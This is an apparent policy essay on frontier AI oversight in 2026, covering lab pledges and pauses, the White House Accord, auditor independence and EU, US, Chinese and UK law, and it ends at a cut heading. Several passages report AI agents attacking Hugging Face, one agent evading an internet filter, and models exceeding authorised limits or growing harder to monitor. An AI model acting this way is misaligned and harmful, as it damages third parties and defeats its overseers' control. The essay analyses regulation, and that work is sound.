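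Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened. The employee who led the rewrite argues in *responsible scaling policy v3* that people had come to see the old policy as a promise to pause even if other labs did not, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. GovAI cautiously agrees that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. It adds that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

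I would not dismiss that defence, but a pledge does more than describe what a company expects to do.

It also gives employees, customers and journalists a fixed standard to hold the company to, and the new wording leaves them with less. The change came at an awkward time, two weeks after Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its AI-research threshold. That doesn't prove a motive, since the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

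Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model over the AI-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the danger, in which case Anthropic promises to match them. If several labs are close together and one is careless, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to. This is also the most likely situation, since the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

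On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but the difference affects outside review. Anthropic must let outsiders review a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model over the threshold. Otherwise it has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation.

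On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless moved the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) describes the step in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

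This is good evidence that a lab can slow down without a pledge or an order, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up at most about a quarter of it.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's pauses followed specific failures. On 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

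On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

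No government is known to have ordered any of these steps. OpenAI was under pressure from Congress and the press, but it also gave up a product launch, which is a sacrifice for a company that competes on releases. However, staff had seen agents misbehaving in May and June and let the tests continue, so the first pause came only after another company had been harmed. The second pause came within weeks of the restart, which suggests that OpenAI had resumed too early. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so the shelving didn't delay the series for long.

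### What six companies promised the president

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but his company is not among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control they agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
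2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The reports therefore stay inside the company. Görgen objects that no public authority receives them or can punish a breach. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for breaking it without specifying them. The government could still use its other powers against a company that broke its promises. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, might treat a public promise of an audit as deceptive if the company never intended to hire an auditor.

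The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company's auditor could therefore spend months attacking its controls while another's only reads the documentation, and both companies could report a successful audit.

CNA lists the deadlines the White House announced after officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors will start work up to a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to apply. The dates are still useful, because anyone can see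 on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor.

### Who checks the labs from outside?

An outside checker's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the checker, what the checker sees and whom the checker may tell.

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed them in September and committed Anthropic to using them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Their great advantage is that they can investigate problems as they arise. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from records that OpenAI gave them afterwards, whereas an embedded evaluator could have asked about the June alarm that same month.

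But a lab that invites evaluators can also choose them, limit what they publish and ask them to leave. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and report to it. Evaluators embedded in labs would need similar protection to act independently. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI, which also helps its independence, but a charity can't easily staff every lab without charging.

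Auditors hired by the lab have a clearer job but a more obvious conflict of interest. Under the Accord, the company chooses and pays the auditor, who examines its controls, and the board receives the result. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are better because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Reviewers may criticise the company openly, provided they don't reveal confidential information. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they review a document the company wrote and have no right to search its systems.

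Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a lab in public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk assessment but agreed that the danger was low. This is more informative than a pass or a fail because readers can see which parts of the reasoning METR accepted.

| Checker | Who pays | Who chooses | What the checker sees | Whom the checker tells |
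|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the agreement | The lab | Internal work, with access like an employee's | Depends on the agreement |
| Reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Report | Not fixed in the policy | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The report, with few or no redactions | The public |
| Auditor under the Accord | The lab | The lab | Controls, monitoring and detection | A committee of the lab's board |
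| Auditor of a listed US company | The company | A committee of its board | Accounts and financial controls | That committee and investors |

Finance shows how auditing can fail when the client pays. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it as a client. Enron went bankrupt that December. An investigation for Enron's board, led by William Powers (2002), concluded that Andersen had apparently failed to tell the board about its concerns over Enron's internal controls.

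Enron had internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that received the auditor's reports, much as the Accord requires. Its auditor could also have applied a detailed set of accounting rules, for which the labs have no equivalent. In 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect auditors, stopped them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and put board committees in charge of hiring them. Companies still pay their auditors, so Congress evidently thought that inspection and liability could make this arrangement tolerable.

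Some states have started to pass laws on AI auditing. Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315, and two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create what Crowell & Moring calls a validation process for AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. The original SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged labs to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

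Requiring audits, as in Illinois, prevents a lab from cancelling one when money is short or the findings look bad. Vetting auditors, as in California, makes it harder for a lab to hire a sympathetic one. The lab would normally still pay its auditor, as companies do in finance, which creates a conflict of interest. A state could reduce that conflict by assigning the auditor and charging the lab a fee. It could also require the auditor to send serious findings to a regulator as well as to the lab's board.

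### Why labs ask for a law

A lab's promises don't bind its competitors. In July senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support. The pauses since then show that labs can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not that one could do so for a year while its customers moved to a rival.

An agreement between labs would relieve that pressure, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to offer less. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down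 on its own, but they object to a collective decision, which they argue makes subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and three executives publicly endorsing a fourth's essay is weak evidence of one. If they do prove it, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and left any such exception to Congress.

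Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that the labs didn't need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies have continued to cooperate. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would decide, among other things, how labs report incidents. Shared reporting rules are easier to defend in court than a shared limit on how fast labs develop AI, because they don't restrict what a company sells.

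In November Amodei proposed a law that would deal with the competitive pressure more directly. Labs would have to assess a model's dangers before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Regulators could block its release, or even its training, if they found the danger unacceptable. He also wants limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop more capable successors. The law would bind every American lab at once, so no lab would need to make an agreement with its rivals.

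### Are the labs writing rules for their own benefit?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

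Amodei has the stronger argument in that exchange. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would struggle to train a frontier model anyway, so the law did little to protect Anthropic from small competitors. But large companies can also benefit from regulation by getting strict rules replaced with weak ones, and some of what happened in 2026 fits that description.

Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said it also set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law. Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its delay of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that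 those costs were substantial. They are good evidence that the company doesn't care only about profit, but little evidence of whether a particular clause in its bill would protect the public.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized the labs' proposed coordination, calling it a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper has its own interest here, since Amodei also wants to slow China's progress. President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", so a company trying to capture federal regulation would first have had to persuade him to regulate.

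Amodei's November proposal is much harder to explain as regulatory capture than the draft bill is, because the proposal would let a regulator stop Anthropic from training a model. Companies that only want light rules seldom ask for that. The test will be whether Anthropic supports a bill with this power when Congress is ready to pass one, and whether it still asks Congress to override the state laws in exchange.

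## What can the law now make a lab do?

No American regulator can block a model's release or training because the model is too dangerous, a power Amodei asked for in November. The European Commission has had part of that power since August 2026, and China has required official approval for public chatbots since 2023. Under most other laws, the labs themselves establish the facts about their models.

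### Four kinds of duty

The easiest way to compare these laws is by how much a state has to find out for itself.

The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan and follow it. The lab writes the plan, so officials only have to notice when the lab breaks it, and an employee or a journalist may supply the evidence. A heavier duty is to submit to an audit, in which an outsider checks the lab's claims. Officials need to know whether the auditor understands the model, but they don't need to understand it themselves.

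State testing requires more of a government, because officials must examine the model with their own staff and tools. The lab can usually keep selling the model during the tests. If the lab needs permission to sell the model, it has to wait for an answer, so officials must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one quickly.

| Law or bill | Main duty for labs | Position in early December 2026 |
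|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a plan and follow it | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Submit to audit | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Publish and follow rules of conduct, and submit to state testing on demand | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Disclose information and submit some research to audit | Bill under revision |
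| American AI Security Act (US) | Submit to state testing, and usually act on the result before release | Bill introduced in November |
| China's rules on generative AI | Obtain permission | In force since August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | No bill passed |

Trump's order of 2 June is missing from the table because it imposes no duty on the labs.

### What the EU can demand

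The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with abilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The European Commission can also designate other models, for example because of their abilities or number of users. That power will become more important as algorithms improve. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the compute in a little over two years.

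The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model with up-to-date methods, reduce the dangers it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Models on the market before then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), but the leading labs' best models are all newer, so the later deadline doesn't apply to them.

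Labs can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask other labs more questions.

Under the rules described so far, labs test themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to use Article 91 to request the documents a lab has to keep and any other information the Office needs to check compliance.

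If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the connection software developers normally use) or other technical means, including source code. It must state in the request its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

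Article 93 lets the Commission require a lab to reduce a danger, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a lab to reduce a danger only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set that condition for a recall, even though a recall is much harsher. Any measure must, however, be "necessary and appropriate", and a lab fighting a recall in court would surely ask to see the evaluation.

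Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the lab broke the safety rules, gave misleading answers, withheld access or ignored a required measure. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so paying the fine to avoid an examination would be very expensive.

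These powers have gaps. Access through an API might cover only the version that customers use, and the Office would have to argue that "further appropriate technical means" include a version without safeguards. The Act also doesn't require labs to show the Office a model before release, so officials may start examining it only after the public has it.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate the labs' models independently. The EU now has the authority, but computing resources and expertise are still scarce. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

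### Three months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office titled them "Simple request for information" and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

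Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of letters. In the first, the Commission asked developers about safety, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The second went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission can make a request either as a simple request or by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company need not reply to a simple request about an AI system but can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine and makes no exception for simple requests, so a lab that ignored one would be taking a considerable risk.

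In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time the companies got their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In October the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an inquiry into the two companies over their agents' attacks.

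On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the labs sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission, despite its binding powers, was therefore in a similar position to the Australian agency that waited for OpenAI's email. The right to demand records is of little use when a lab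 has missed an incident, because it may not know which records to hand over.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. By late November, the Commission had announced none of these harsher steps. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify the labs' statements about their compute and test results, since the strictest duties depend on what the labs declare.

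Three months is too short to conclude that it never will. Christoph notes that the first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, produced no fines within a year either. The Commission does punish large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in search results. But officials can check Google's search rankings themselves, whereas they need a lab's help to see most of what its agents do.

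### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The inquiry may fail over whether the EU AI Act applies, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the main model was an unreleased prototype. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the attacks.

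A Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply during testing, but said it becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This is sensible policy, because a company whose servers an agent has broken into suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But the testing exclusion depends on how the lab is using the model and whether it has put the model on the market, not on where the damage occurs.

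The Commission has two other arguments. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent on the open internet is in such conditions, though OpenAI never meant to test it there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can apply to a model used internally if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

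The safest argument may concern the models that a lab sells. Article 55, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", sale or use. If OpenAI sells a model in Europe, the Commission can therefore ask what went wrong while the company was building it. This argument would not cover a prototype that OpenAI never releases, but labs intend to sell most of the models that are expensive to train.

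The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for these models until 2 August. OpenAI could also argue, then, that a fine for the attack itself would apply the new powers retroactively. It could not make that argument about a misleading answer in November.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows a year later and, after amendments, closely resembles it.

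| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and annual revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
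| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore covers the leading labs and excludes almost every start-up, even without the revenue test.

Both laws turn a voluntary safety framework into a legal obligation. Before SB 53, a lab that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment, but now California's attorney general can sue it. Employees are the most likely to know that a lab has skipped a promised test, and those who report serious dangers have legal protection.

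But the lab still decides what to promise. Under SB 53, it can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could legally have dropped its pledge to pause. A lab is also safer from prosecution if its framework is vague, so the law may discourage promises that outsiders can check.

Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents broke into a company without injuring anyone, so the incident did not meet the first criterion, and whether it met the second is debatable.

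New York's shorter deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so it will help only if developers make that determination promptly. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule of this kind would have cut almost four weeks from the delay, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated lower fines and an approach closer to California's. New York still gets a new office inside its financial regulator to oversee developers and read what they submit.

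### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called federal pre-emption, but so far it has not done this for state laws on frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

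The main attempt at a compromise was a draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026 by two House members, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, it would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and the suspension would then have ended unless Congress renewed it. In exchange, the draft would have imposed federal transparency rules and outside audits.

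Both also worked on the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 30 days, for example, a full suspension of state laws would cancel California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one, but Trahan's version would keep both. Labs would not get the single national rulebook they want, because any state could still set stricter rules.

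Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats hold at least 259 seats. A federal law therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

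### How many reviews would Washington have to run?

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary review of new models with a compulsory one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, with information about its training and safety tests, before its release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

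The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Nobody knows how many models the bill would cover. If six labs each submitted four a year, counting major updates, the NSA would receive 24. If each review took 30 days, an average of about two would be running at once (24 × 30 ÷ 365). At 60 days, the average would be about four. An early draft of Trump's June order allowed up to 90 days, which would have meant about six.

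A review might need ten people, including specialists in computer security and weapons, engineers to draw out the model's abilities, and someone to read the logs. Two reviews at once would occupy 20 people, and four would occupy 40. But releases don't come at even intervals. If they came at random, the NSA would need four teams (40 people) under the 30-day limit, or seven (70 people) under the 60-day limit, to have enough at least 95% of the time. The peaks could be higher in practice, because labs often hurry to answer a rival's launch.

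The reviewers would also need colleagues to build new tests as models outgrow the old ones. A total of about 100 people seems realistic, roughly AISI's size and about three times CAISI's estimated staff. If each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $40 million a year. The federal government could easily afford that, but it would have more trouble finding 100 suitable people who can get security clearances.

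The rule on missed deadlines means that the review depends on adequate staffing. With too few reviewers, models would be released without review, and an administration that disliked the law could cause this by not hiring. But without the rule, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing their work. American merger law has a similar compromise. Companies must report a large merger and wait, usually 30 days, but they can complete it if the authorities do not act. A better rule for dangerous models might let the NSA extend the deadline when a test has already produced a worrying result, and allow labs to release other models on time.

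The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A blunter House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials would still need a way to identify those models.

A government can also attach conditions to its own purchases. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that in May Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring labs to pass a security review to win federal contracts. This would put less pressure on a lab with few federal customers, and Anthropic has already risked a $200 million contract over terms it disliked.

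### China requires approval first

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion, which includes any general chatbot, must first complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can question the company, test the service and send the filing back, so in practice the company needs their approval before it launches.

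The company does most of the testing. Under an official technical standard, it must prepare at least 2,000 questions to test what the model writes, and a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of that second set. The standard also limits refusals of harmless questions to 5%, so a company cannot pass by making a chatbot that refuses everything.

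By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had accepted 346 services. It could process so many partly because these tests are easy to repeat. An official can read a chatbot's answer about a banned political subject and immediately decide whether it is acceptable. Testing whether a model can take over a corporate network requires a simulated network and people who know how to attack it.

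The Chinese system therefore offers limited lessons for dangerous-capability testing. It mainly controls model output shown to the public in mainland China, and a company that uses a model only for its own research needs no approval. Any checks Kimi K3 had passed in China did not keep it from attempting the British and American hacking tests.

China is still strong evidence that a state can make AI companies wait for permission. Its regulator did not need to match the companies' technical skill, because the companies know the government decides which services may operate. Officials could add tests for hacking or weapons capabilities to the same procedure because they already have the power to refuse a launch, which American legislators are still arguing about.

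### Britain tests without a statute

Britain's AISI can measure dangerous abilities better than most governments can, but no British law requires a lab to let it test the lab's models. Soon after taking office in July 2024, the Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models. Chatham House writes that the government has since concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning the business environment more closely with that of the United States.

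Labs selling to British customers still have to obey the rest of British law. For example, the data-protection regulator can fine a company that misuses personal data. But it would have no grounds to act against a model that could design a cyberattack without using personal data. If AISI found such an ability before a release, ministers could warn likely victims and ask the lab to fix it, but they could do little else.

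The voluntary approach has advantages. Labs may be more open with testers who help them fix weaknesses than with inspectors who might use those weaknesses against them. A British law could also lead a lab to launch later in Britain, or not at all, because the British market is much smaller than the American or European one.

These are good arguments against making every release wait for AISI's approval, but weaker arguments against a right of access. The dispute in September, when the White House wanted American officials to see new models first, showed how quickly voluntary access can disappear. Parliament could require any lab that sells a frontier model in Britain to give AISI a version without safeguards by a fixed date, and fine labs that refuse. The White House could still press American labs to hold their models back, but they would have to weigh that pressure against losing British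 sales.

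## Must a regulator be able to build what it regulates?

Regulators rarely make the products they oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, regularly turns down companies' cancer drugs, though it doesn't develop any itself. Yet many arguments for the labs' power rest on the assumption that a state that can't build or fully test a frontier model can't regulate one either.

A regulator has to specify the evidence it wants, verify what it receives and refuse permission if the evidence falls short. Suppose a lab claims that its new model can't take over a small company's network. Officials could specify a hundred runs on a cyber range like The Last Ones, with a fixed token budget, then verify the result by reading the logs and repeating ten of the runs. If the model finished the range, or the lab withheld the logs, they could refuse to let the model go on sale. They would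 need enough expertise to choose a sensible test and notice a bad one, but they would not need to train a model.

Few governments can do all of this for frontier AI. Britain's AISI can specify and verify well, but it has no legal power to refuse approval. China's internet regulator has that power, but it mostly asks for evidence about what a chatbot writes.

### Medicines: the maker runs the trials

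American drug companies test their own products and, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, send the results to a team of the agency's doctors, statisticians, chemists and other scientists. The agency does limited research but doesn't test the drugs itself. It has generally expected two well-designed clinical trials, because a single positive result could come from chance or bias. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in both of two independent trials.

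The agency also checks that the trials happened as the company describes. FDA reviewers audit the data that matter most to the decision, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The FDA also sends inspectors to trial sites, although it has had fewer than 100 inspectors for thousands of sites. GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the agency in *Clinical Research* for not evaluating its efforts to reverse the decline in inspector numbers. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that some inspectors were frustrated that the FDA's drugs centre overrode their recommendations.

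So the FDA verifies less than its reputation suggests. Its reliance on companies still works fairly well because a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, so a company that submits weak or confusing data delays its own product. If the agency isn't satisfied, it sends a letter explaining why, as UNC's *U.S. New Drug Application & FDA Approvals* describes.

### Aircraft: Boeing's employees sign for the regulator

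The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets some manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from NASA and several countries' aviation regulators, found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing had withheld the fact that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while the FAA's guidance assumed about four. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of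 the employees who acted for the FAA reported potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

The FAA didn't need to be able to build an airliner to prevent the 737 MAX crashes. An engineer who knew what MCAS could do might have asked what would happen if the single sensor it relied on failed. Delegation failed because the people checking the work depended on Boeing for their careers and the agency lost track of a change to the aircraft. The FAA still had the power to refuse approval, and after the second crash it kept the MAX grounded for 20 months.

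### Banks: a lower estimate saves money

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, once supervisors had approved the models. A lower estimate meant a bank needed less capital.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found, using data on German loans, that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the capital rules, had banks assess the same hypothetical loans. Their models differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points at the most extreme banks.

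In 2017 the committee restricted banks' use of their own models and set a floor on the results. A bank's risk-weighted total for its loans must now be at least 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. If a bank's model produces $50 billion and the formula produces $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion.

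Supervisors can apply the floor without finding the error in anyone's model, which makes it a good precedent for AI. A regulator could require every lab to take certain precautions, however low the lab estimates the danger to be. Keeping training runs off the live internet is a plausible candidate, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) already describes it as the responsible approach.

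### Cars: the state runs its own tests

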